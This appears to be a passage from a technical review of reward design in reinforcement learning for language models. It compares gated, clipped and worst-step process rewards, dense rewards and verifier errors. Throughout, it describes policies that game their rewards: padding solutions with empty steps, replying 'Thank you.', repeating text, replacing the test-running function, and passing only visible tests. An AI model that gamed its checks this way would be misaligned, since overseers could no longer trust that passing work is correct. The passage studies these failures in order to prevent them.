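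These runs suggest that a gate matters most when the policy can reach an exploit, training is strong enough to amplify it, and the check succeeds often enough to offer a better signal. The experiments vary several of these conditions at once, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

### Weighted sums and banded scores

Tao and colleagues compared HERO's banded score with weighted sums of a matcher's result and a reward model's score. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems with easy-to-verify answers. The first column of scores averages four benchmarks that a program can grade. The second shows scores that GPT-4o assigned on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with hard-to-verify answers.

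| Reward | Easy-to-verify benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Matcher alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, 0.1 on the matcher | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on the matcher | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 on the matcher | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best weighted sum was barely better than the matcher alone, while HERO was clearly better than both. HERO also gives extra weight to difficult prompts, which the sums did not, so the fairest comparison for the bands is HERO without that weighting. This reduces HERO's lead over the best sum on the easy-to-verify benchmarks from 3.3 points to 2.1.

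These figures measure accuracy, not gaming. For the weighted sums, the paper reports neither the learned score over time nor scores from a second reward model. The sums may have done badly because the policy exploited the reward model, or because the reward model's scores, if they were not rescaled, outweighed the matcher's. The dip at a weight of 0.9 fits neither explanation well, since that reward should be closest to the matcher's.

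Tao and colleagues also tested which part of the banded score helps. With fixed rewards for both passing and failing outputs, the policy scored 59.4 on the easy-to-verify benchmarks. Grading only the passing outputs by their learned scores raised this to 60.3, grading only the failing ones raised it to 61.4, and grading both raised it to 62.0. On HardVerify-Math, the scores in the same order were 62.2, 65.2, 68.4 and 73.2.

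Graded rewards for failing outputs helped most in HERO, whereas ReCode did best when failing programs got no credit for their reasoning. One possible reason for the difference is that HERO's reward model was scoring the kind of problem it had been trained on.

Wider bands gave the learned score more influence, and the best width depended on the data. On easy-to-verify training problems, the average score fell from 62.0 to 60.3 to 59.4 as the half-width of each band grew from 0.05 to 0.1 to 0.2. The widest bands gave no gain over fixed rewards. On mixed training problems, the middle half-width did best, with scores of 56.4, 58.8 and 58.1 for the same three settings.

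Training on the reward model alone collapsed on hard-to-verify and mixed problems, but the paper has no training curves for HERO on those problems, which would be the most useful comparison. The published curves for HERO cover only easy-to-verify problems, where training on the reward model alone was also stable. For hard-to-verify problems, the paper gives final scores of 56.8 for HERO and 55.1 for the reward model alone. Since the score of 55.1 does not reveal the collapse, the score of 56.8 cannot show that the bands would have prevented one. Tao and colleagues warn that a policy may still exploit the reward model's remaining biases.

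HERO's largest gain may overstate the improvement in accuracy, because it appeared on HardVerify-Math, which GPT-4o graded. In Su's experiment with factual questions, GPT-4o accepted more answers when they had headings and bold text. A reward model that favours such formatting could therefore raise a policy's score without making its answers more accurate. This effect can't explain the smaller gain on benchmarks that a program graded.

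### Other comparisons from 2026

*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) repeated the comparison of no gate, a soft gate and a hard gate, using a 7-billion-parameter maths model. A language-model judge scored the reasoning from 1 to 5. The model's accuracy was 39.13% without a gate, 41.30% with the soft gate and 45.65% with the hard gate. The share of wrong answers whose reasoning scored 3 or more was 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and zero with the hard gate.

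The order matches ReCode's, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 46 of the 151 problems were outside the training set, so the accuracies correspond to 18, 19 and 21 correct answers. Most problems ask for a proof, and the judge also decides whether the proof is correct, so the gate is itself a learned reward. The exact zero may also reflect the reward rule rather than the policy's writing, because a hard gate by definition cancels the reasoning score of every wrong answer.

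*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) measures gaming more clearly, using agents that edit videos. One version of the training added a fixed-weight score for the agent's process to the reward for its result. After update 30, the process score kept rising while the reward for results fell. In the final evaluation, 44.1% of the agent's attempts hit a limit before it delivered a video, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on results alone.

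The remedy was to phase out the process score instead of gating it. Reducing its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the average on three types of task to 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on results alone. On a fourth type, the agent improved by 0.141 over its starting score, compared with 0.050. The learned score evidently helped early in training and did harm later, and a short experiment could easily miss the harm.

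The effect of a gate can depend on the task. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a correctness check with a discriminator, a learned model that compares the policy's outputs with human ones. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them made little difference for fixing bugs, but a large difference on a coding task where the policy could easily learn to cheat the check. On that task, the discriminator recognised the cheating, and multiplication removed the reward for it. The learned score was therefore the safeguard, a role the hard check usually has.

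*What Broke & Why* (2026), an engineering report, describes reward hacking that ended when rewards for good behaviour were multiplied by a function of correctness. Several of the report's ablations were unfinished, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

A hard gate may be a poor choice when the main reward is not pass or fail. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) studied rewards that favour shorter outputs. When the main reward was a continuous learned score, applying the length term only above a threshold made replies too short and gave worse results than multiplying the score by that term. With a pass-or-fail reward, the two methods are mathematically equivalent. ReCode's success with a hard gate may therefore depend on having a real test result as the condition.

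Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, used a reward model that reads only the policy's plan for solving a maths problem, and counted its score only when the final answer was correct. Across three models, average accuracy was 1.87 to 2.93 points higher than with correctness and format rewards alone. Like ReCode's main result, this supports adding a learned score that counts only when the answer passes a hard check, but it does not measure reward hacking.

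In one experiment, however, adding a final-answer check to a process reward reduced accuracy. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small model scored 33.13 on GSM8K before training, 53.75 after training on final answers alone and 63.73 after training on process rewards alone. Mixtures of the two scored between 49.30 and 61.10. The lowest-scoring mixture put 90% of its weight on final answers, yet it scored below final answers alone, so a difference of four points may be partly noise. Still, training on a process reward does not always lead to collapse.

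### Dense rewards at equal cost

The largest null result comes from Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* A dense reward gives different credit to different parts of a solution, as a PRM does. The team did 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study.

Their main dense reward came from the check. They cut each solution at five points, sampled several continuations from each cut, and used the share that reached the right answer as the value of the solution so far. They then credited each segment with the change in value between its start and its end. They also tested critics, small learned models that predict this value without sampling.

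After the same number of updates, the sampled reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the four continuations sampled at each cut made up 91% of all the tokens generated. With the same token budget, the sampled reward finished 14.3 points behind ordinary GRPO, and with the same training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. In a later study, Singh and colleagues gave four versions of the dense reward as much training time as ordinary GRPO needed, and none did better.

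This is relevant to the gains that other studies attribute to denser feedback, but it does not test gating directly, because none of these rewards came from a reward model trained on preferences or labelled steps. ReCode, VeriGate and HERO all compare methods by training steps and don't count the compute used to run the reward model. Running the reward model takes much less compute than sampling continuations, but the difference can still matter when gains are small. In the study by Singh and colleagues, one critic finished 0.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal training time.

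One of their results also resembles reward hacking. Adding the sampled reward with a small weight made no detectable difference, but with a large weight the policy finished 12.4 points behind ordinary GRPO. During training with the large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, while outputs were about as long as in the low-weight runs. The policy also moved about 30 times as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

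The updates still agreed closely with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy, so Singh and colleagues suspect over-optimisation rather than a misdirected reward. If they are right, a dense reward can do harm when optimised too strongly, even if all its information comes from a correctness check.

### Seeds, run length and baselines

The table compares the three main ablations.

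| Study | Policy size | Training steps | Reward without a gate or bands | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 7 billion | 500 | Tests plus learned score | Learned score over time |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 900 | Learned score only | Outside PRM, inspected outputs |
| Tao and colleagues | 4 billion | About 300 | Weighted sums | None |

None of the three reports repeated the training runs in its ablation. Tao and colleagues average their easy-to-verify results over eight seeds, but the seeds apparently apply to sampling answers from one trained policy, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. The only difference between HERO with fixed rewards and the matcher alone should be the prompt weights, yet this version of HERO scored about a point higher on both measures. Unless the weights caused that difference, training runs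 can differ by about a point by chance.

Small gains from a few runs often disappear when the experiment is repeated. Singh and colleagues tested a different method, choosing better training prompts, and found a gain in six runs of one model that did not reappear in eighteen new runs. VeriGate's 40-point improvement on GSM8K is too large to dismiss as chance, but most of the differences of one to four points between reward rules need more runs to confirm.

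Short runs can make an ungated reward look safer than it is. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier seemed reliable for about 450 iterations before the policy learned to exploit it. HERO's training curves end at 300 steps and ReCode's ablation ends at 500, so longer training might reveal exploits in both the ungated and gated policies. These experiments also used small models, and a more capable policy may find exploits that these did not.

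The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. Singh and colleagues raised the accuracy of ordinary GRPO by 1.9 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter model just by doubling the learning rate, although the same change hurt a larger model. In the VeriGate paper, the headline improvement of about 20% for the smaller model appears to be the mean of the relative gains on six benchmarks, and AMC accounts for most of it. Average accuracy rose from 24.8 to 27.8. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that uses no PRM, averaged 26.6 and scored 44.40 on MATH500, above VeriGate's 41.60.

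## Learned rewards that are still gamed beside a correctness check

Rewarding correct answers does not by itself stop a policy from exploiting a learned reward. In several experiments, researchers trained a policy with both rewards, and the learned reward still ruined it. Some researchers have responded by limiting how much a policy can gain from the learned reward, and others have removed that reward from every task a program can check.

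### Where the check leaves room

When training simply adds the correctness reward and the learned reward, a policy can trade correct answers for a higher learned score. Process reward models (PRMs) make this especially easy because every extra step can add to the total. Capping the learned score may not prevent it, as ReCode showed in a run that simply summed the two rewards.

A policy can also exploit the learned score on prompts that have no check. Large training runs often mix maths and code with open-ended requests, where the learned score is nearly the whole reward. Behaviour learned on these requests can carry over to checked prompts. This may explain the decline in Codeforces performance reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, since the helpfulness reward model was trained only on questions that did not require reasoning.

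Even a check that applies to every prompt leaves most of the output untested. A matcher passes any solution with the right answer, however long, repetitive or badly reasoned it is. The policy can also exploit the layout. In one experiment in *Stop Summation*, the software treated each blank line as the end of a step, and a badly chosen baseline penalised solutions with more steps. The policy stopped writing blank lines, so the PRM scored each solution as a single step. A matcher would give the same result with or without the blank lines.

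### A PRM that rewarded empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early and clear demonstration of the first problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with PPO, which is older than GRPO and compares each output with a predicted reward instead of with a group of other outputs. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model (PRM) added a score of up to 1 for every step.

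The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one published example, the task is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The solution begins with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and continues with "Establish formula" and "Solve" without giving a formula or solving anything. Later steps are just single words and an emoji. The rewards for this output total 146.42.

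The correctness check covered every problem, but it added only a fixed amount for a correct answer, while the sum of the step scores had no limit. Six empty steps scored at 0.95 each add 5.7 points, more than a correct answer earns. Even "Step nothing.", which the PRM scored at 0.13, raises the total, and 39 such steps outweigh a correct answer.

The PRM's training labels may explain why empty steps scored so well. For each step in the training data, a larger model wrote eight continuations, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. A capable model can still finish the problem after a step that adds nothing. These labels therefore identify steps that spoil a solution, but they don't distinguish empty steps from useful ones.

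The table shows the resulting accuracy on MATH. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Check alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Check plus outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Check plus PRM, after one pass through the data | 11.16 | 14.68 |
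| Check plus normalised PRM, after two passes | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Check plus normalised PRM, after five passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Check plus clipped PRM | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Check plus PRM differences | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Check plus clipped PRM differences | 31.44 | 28.20 |

One pass with the plain PRM score cut greedy accuracy to less than half its level before training, and later passes lowered it further. With normalised step scores, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the policy performed almost as well after two passes as the one trained on the check alone, but by the fifth it had collapsed too.

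The outcome reward model neither helped nor hurt. It predicts whether the final answer is correct, which the check already establishes, so it added little information. It also gives one score per solution, so the policy could not raise that score by writing more steps.

### Clipping and differences

Gao and colleagues then tested two changes that remove the profit from extra steps. The clipping rule replaces each step score s with

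min(s − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above η earns nothing, and a step below it loses reward. An extra step can therefore never raise the total, although the rule may now encourage solutions with too few steps.

The difference rule rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no process reward, because the correctness check already covers the answer, and the step before it keeps its full score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. From the second step onward, the rewards add up to 0.8, the second step's score. Because the later scores always cancel, adding a hundred empty steps to the end of the solution would not change the total process reward counted from the first step.

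This makes correct solutions score higher than incorrect ones again, because the process reward can add at most 1 point from any step onward, while a correct answer earns 5. A policy may still learn to produce steps that the PRM overrates, but repeating them no longer earns unlimited reward.

Gao and colleagues found weaknesses in two simpler remedies by padding a correct solution with nonsense such as "Step done.", a repeated step from the middle, or repeats of the last sentence. With a fixed penalty per step, some padded versions still had a higher total reward than the original. Dividing the total by the number of steps also failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

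With both changes, the PRM stopped doing harm, but its benefit was small. Greedy accuracy was 0.86 points higher than with the check alone, while changing the batch size in a separate comparison that used only the check moved it by up to 1.66 points. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the change in greedy accuracy on MATH ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points. Sampled accuracy improved for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, so the PRM may have made good solutions somewhat more consistent.

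The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes two later methods that also limit the influence of a learned score. CAPO gives every token the result of the correctness check, then subtracts reward from tokens in steps that a language model judges to be wrong. As with clipping, a policy gains nothing from extra steps that merely look good. PPR instead puts the check and the step scores on a common scale before computing advantages.

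### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* traces the problem to the usual practice, also followed in VeriGate, of crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. In the paper's example, a wrong solution has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The PRM gave the planning steps positive scores and several of the calculation steps negative ones. The sums were +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the planning steps and negative for every step after them. Training on this solution would make the planning more probable and the calculation less probable, even though the solution was wrong.

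Policies trained this way behaved accordingly. One answered a trigonometry problem with seven neatly titled steps that named the identities it might use, but it never calculated anything.

PURE, the method that the paper proposes, scores a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and the steps after it receive zero. In practice, PURE approximates this by replacing each score sᵢ with

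sᵢ · exp(−sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/T)

and then summing as usual. The weights favour low scores, and more strongly so when T is small. With the paper's setting of T = 0.1, steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have a total of about 0.20. Another step at 0.9 would hardly change it. In the wrong solution described above, a milder setting already made the total negative for all nine steps, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect one.

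The researchers trained their own PRM on human-labelled steps, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. In the mixed reward, the PRM scored every solution, and a correctness check added a point for each correct answer on a random tenth of the problems, the only ones with known answers.

Comparing four of the runs separates the effect of the new credit rule from the effect of the check.

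| Credit rule | PRM alone | PRM plus known answers for a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of later scores | Collapse at step 25 | Collapse at step 25 |
| Worst step | Reward hacking from step 270 | Stable |

With summed scores, checking against known answers did not delay the collapse. By step 80, both policies averaged about 30 on five maths benchmarks, compared with 39.5 for the original model. Only a tenth of the problems had a check, so this result alone does not rule out that checking every problem would have helped. Gao and colleagues' experiments make that unlikely, because their check covered every problem and the plain PRM still outweighed it.

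The worst-step rule made the PRM usable for much longer, but it also created an incentive to write less. Each additional step is another chance of a low score, so the safest output is a very short one with no errors. That fits the "Thank you." replies and empty outputs that eventually appeared.

Checking against known answers prevented this last exploit, because "Thank you." earns no point on a checked problem. The mixed run stayed stable even though its learning rate was twice that of the PRM-only run, and a higher rate normally makes instability more likely.

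### How much a tenth of the answers can do

Surprisingly few known answers were enough. Suppose a policy would normally solve 70% of the problems. Answering "Thank you." instead lowers its reward by an average of 0.7 points on checked problems, but by only 0.07 points across all problems. Any exploit that raised the process score by more than 0.07 would still increase the total reward. The run remained stable, so this exploit presumably earned less than that or the policy rarely tried it. A more rewarding exploit might require many more checked problems or a larger reward for passing.

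The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks. Every run that used the PRM applied the worst-step rule. The policies trained on the correctness check alone were given problems that all had known answers.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM alone | Check alone | PRM plus a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
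| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for the second model with the PRM alone, but the five individual scores average 48.3. Its best average, 53.3, also depends heavily on one small test. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60%, a difference of nine problems. Without AMC23, the mixed reward's lead shrinks from five points to about 0.6.

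The other two models scored 2.0 and 2.7 points higher with the mixture than with the better single reward, so the mixture probably helps somewhat. But the paper lists the same five scores twice, once for Qwen2.5-7B with the PRM alone and once for a mixed run, so one of those labels is presumably wrong.

These scores don't reflect the reward hacking at step 270, because they come from the best version saved during each run. A developer who relied on the PRM alone would have to know when to stop training. Training with the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the steps needed with the check alone.

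### A collapse among answers that passed

When the researchers doubled the process score in the stable mixture, training collapsed at step 365 in a run with Qwen2.5-7B. They tracked how many responses hit the length limit and measured repetition with a program that looks for identical stretches of text.

Training continued normally up to step 360. Wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and no response that passed the check had hit the length limit or counted as highly repetitive. At step 361, such responses passed for the first time. Within five updates the policy was repeating itself everywhere, and reward and accuracy fell sharply.

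The researchers blame repetitive responses that passed the correctness check. The check covered only the answer, and the PRM did not penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

They tried to repair the check by marking highly repetitive responses as wrong, but this did not help much because the policy began to repeat the same content in different words, which their program could not detect. If this run also had known answers for only a tenth of the problems, marking a response as wrong could lower its reward only on those problems, while the doubled process score still applied to all of them. That would also help explain why the repair did little.

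The timing supports the researchers' account but does not prove it, because responses that pass while repeating themselves could be either the cause of the collapse or its first visible sign. The collapse was too fast for occasional inspection to catch. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 50 steps, and the whole collapse happened between two copies.

### Removing the learned reward from checkable tasks

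DeepSeek instead trained R1's reasoning on rules alone. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this choice to the risk of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. It also lists PRMs among the project's unsuccessful attempts and gives reasons specific to them. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step is correct. Labels from a model may be unreliable, and people cannot label enough steps by hand. The paper also calls reward hacking inevitable once a learned PRM is used in training.

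DeepSeek did find PRMs useful for ranking several finished solutions. The PRM in *Stop Summation* raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% for a single attempt to 62.6% when it chose among 1,024 solutions to each problem, but it later rewarded "Thank you" during training. Like the learned verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, it did well on fixed outputs but was not safe to train against.

The main evidence for DeepSeek's choice is how long training could continue. R1-Zero, an experimental model, trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone, and its accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each step used 512 outputs, as in the PURE experiments, where training with the PRM alone lasted 270 steps. This comparison is rough because the models differed enormously in size. DeepSeek also did not compare its rules with a gated learned reward, so its results show that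 a learned reward is unnecessary for these tasks, but not that every way of adding one would fail.

Removing the learned reward makes the model worse outside the checkable tasks. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and the final R1 model scored 87.6.

### A late and brief use of preferences

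In the final stage of training R1, DeepSeek brought learned rewards back for general requests, which received a reward-model score plus a format reward. Reasoning problems received a rule-based reward instead, so a high helpfulness score could never compensate for a wrong answer on a reasoning problem. Habits learned from general requests could still spread, so DeepSeek included those requests only in the last 400 steps.

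DeepSeek had also tried to make the helpfulness model hard to exploit. It trained the model on 66,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. Another model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek discarded pairs without a clear winner. During training, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it. DeepSeek still observed reward hacking with this kind of reward, which suggests that careful training data was not enough to prevent it and that training only briefly against the reward mattered.

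The final stage seems to have avoided serious damage. R1's rating on Codeforces, the contest site where the hacked run's performance had declined, rose from 1,746 to 2,029. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. These last two gains may overstate the improvement for users, because language models grade both benchmarks and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce the preferences for its reward model. The paper gives no results for the same stage with more or fewer than 400 steps of preference rewards, so it is unclear how close the policy was to gaming those rewards.

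Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeat these reasons in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper. Where they had no reliable reward, they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They consider longer training on such tasks, including writing, an unsolved problem.

### The case for keeping some learned signal

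For tasks with known answers, Pan and colleagues instead regard pass-or-fail rewards as a robust foundation but recommend adding a lightweight PRM, because a policy that rarely succeeds learns little from pass-or-fail rewards alone. They also cite a theoretical result that even a perfectly accurate reward can slow training if it hardly varies between outputs.

A developer can add variation to the rewards without using a learned reward. The survey describes reward dithering, which adds small, zero-mean random noise to each pass-or-fail reward before GRPO computes the advantages. According to Pan and colleagues, this made training faster and more stable. In a group where every answer fails, the noise favours a different failure each time, so the policy cannot learn to exploit it as it could a faulty PRM, which pushes in the same direction every time. But the noise doesn't indicate which failure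 came closest to a solution, as a good PRM could.

The experiments with PURE and with clipped differences give the survey's advice only modest support. The PRM sped up learning and raised accuracy a little when the researchers limited its influence, though the largest gain depended on nine problems. Without those limits, it destroyed the policy even with a correctness check running. The faster learning may justify the risk in a short run on problems that the policy seldom solves, but DeepSeek's choice is easier to defend for a run of thousands of steps on problems with known answers.

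## Training that games the tests themselves

A wrong output that passes a check earns the same reward from it as a correct one, so the check doesn't steer training towards the correct output over the wrong one. The wrong output may become more or less common, depending on how the updates work.

### Two outputs with the same reward

A simple example is a policy with one prompt and three possible outputs: a correct one that passes the check, a wrong one that also passes, and a wrong one that fails. Their probabilities are c, w and f. The two passing outputs earn 1 and the other earns 0, so the average reward is p = c + w. A softmax policy stores a number θ for each output and makes the output's probability proportional to e^θ.

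The advantage of each output is its reward minus the average, which is 1 − p for both passing outputs and −p for the failing one. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the output's probability, because a policy learns more often from outputs that it produces more often. The θ of the correct output therefore rises at the rate c(1 − p), and that of the passing wrong output at the rate w(1 − p). Since log(w/c) is the difference between these two θs, it changes at the rate

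(1 − p)(w − c)

If one passing output is already more common than another, training widens the gap between them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives the same formula. GRPO behaves roughly the same way here, because dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage for the prompt by the same factor.

The natural policy gradient measures a step by how far it moves the output probabilities rather than the parameters. It is the update x that solves Fx = g, where g is the ordinary gradient and F is a matrix. If πᵢ is the probability of output i, F has entries πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) on the diagonal and −πᵢπⱼ elsewhere. The list of advantages A solves this equation because entry i of FA is πᵢAᵢ minus πᵢ times the average advantage. The average advantage is zero, so this leaves πᵢAᵢ, which is entry i of the ordinary gradient.

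Under the natural gradient, each θ therefore changes at a rate equal to its output's advantage. Both passing outputs have an advantage of 1 − p, so their θs rise at the same rate and the ratio w/c stays constant.

Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of producing the correct output and a 20% chance of producing a wrong output that passes the tests. The natural gradient raises these probabilities toward 33% and 67%. Under the ordinary gradient, the probability of the correct output rises to about 17%, then falls to about 6.5% by the time 99% of outputs pass. The reward rises throughout. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the wrong output would end at about 6.5% instead.

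When a test gives a wrong output and a correct one the same score, a learned reward can favor one over the other. If it scores the wrong output d points higher, the log ratio of their probabilities, log(w/c), grows at the rate d under the natural gradient. If it scores the correct output higher, the ratio shrinks. The discriminator in *Right in the Right Way* could therefore counteract cheating that the policy had already learned, provided it scores correct outputs higher.

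### Accepted errors in a language model

A language model has no separate number for each output, so an update that favours one output also changes the probabilities of others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out when accepted errors gain ground in that case. Let g_c, g_w and g_f be the average directions in which the parameters must move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs more probable. If q is the share of passing outputs that are wrong, q grows exactly when

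(g_w − g_c) · (g_c − g_f) + q |g_w − g_c|² > 0

The paper calls the left-hand term leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. The other term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. In the three-output example, leakage is −1 and the other term is 2q, so wrongly accepted outputs gain share only if they already make up more than half of the passing outputs. In a language model, leakage can be positive, and wrongly accepted outputs can then grow from a small share.

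In small simulated tasks, correctness improved when errors initially made up 10% of passing outputs. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

The paper also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, against the checker mentioned earlier that compares only the last two digits of an answer. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

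The hint and the fine-tuning made this exploit very easy to find. So the experiment shows how completely an error that passes the tests can displace correct answers, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

The paper also proves that a developer cannot detect such a problem from the training record alone, because the prompts, outputs, rewards and updates would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs. This limit still applies when training penalises drift from the starting model. The proof does not cover a developer who knows more about the task than the checker tests, which is why hidden tests and audits can help.

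### Whether training amplifies the errors

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes errors that the tests accept more common or only preserves the ones the starting model already made. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) described and tested both positions in *Wrong the Same Way*.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered comparison of weak and strengthened test suites, supports the view that policies inherit their errors. According to Li and colleagues, its results suggest that the starting model already wrote the same wrong programs as the trained model. This is consistent with theory. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward. The probability ratio between outputs with equal rewards therefore stays fixed, as it does under the natural gradient.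 As counterevidence, Li and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* (2026), in which reinforcement learning amplified exploits that a small amount of contaminated training data had introduced.

Li and colleagues studied a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. It had only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the exact probability of each. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer without changing the checker's false positive rate.

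| Condition | Wrong share of accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, a different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, the same wrong answer for every problem | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The difference comes from shared parameters. Training on a problem whose checker accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other problems too, while training on a problem whose checker rejects it makes it less likely. Under simplifying assumptions, the answer becomes more likely overall when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. If the policy passes 60% of the time, a wrong answer that works on 80% of problems tends to become more common, and one that works on 5% tends to become less common. Because the pass rate rises during training, an error can spread early and fade later. When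 Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

The ten runs behind the average for the shared wrong answer varied widely. Its final share ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. At the highest learning rates, even errors specific to one problem became more common. The dependable result is that errors accepted on more problems did better at every learning rate at which training converged.

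Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why earlier studies disagree. If the effect also occurs in large language models, a gap in the tests for one programming problem should be less dangerous than a trick that works on every problem.

### Coding models with flawed tests

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research organisation EleutherAI deliberately tried to get models to exploit flawed tests. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker, and used a secure checker as an independent measure. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits in that run were genuine attempts at a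 solution, with bugs that the limited tests had missed.

The variety of exploits may have slowed learning, since a trick that fooled one checker would usually fail with the others. Exploit rates also differed between model families. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When not asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, used them in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen 3 32B.

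Yet Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, readily learned a single exploit in a benchmark of countermeasures. The model could replace the function that ran the tests, and the prompt mentioned only that function's name. Before training, Qwen3-4B used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of its outputs. In every run with the loophole, the model discovered it within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of outputs passed only because of the exploit. In another 14%, the model solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway. The exploit worked on every problem, so its rapid spread fits the account in *Wrong the Same Way*.

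Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on programming problems with one test in the prompt and the others hidden. The model was rewarded for passing the visible test, with a small penalty for long code. In seven of ten untreated runs, the trained model passed the visible test on 90 to 100% of the 60 evaluation problems but passed all the tests on only one (1.7%). Two other runs collapsed and solved nothing, and the last passed the visible test on 8% of problems.

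Given these results, it is hard to claim that policies always inherit their exploits at the original rate. The results also don't show how often policies typically exploit flaws, because the researchers designed these flaws to be exploitable.

### Effects beyond the training task

A policy that learns to exploit flawed tests may also behave badly in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that reward hacking learned in production training can generalise into broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions well outside the original task. Penalising the exploits during training reduced this effect. So did a training prompt that presented the exploits as acceptable, which apparently kept the policy from associating them with other misbehaviour.

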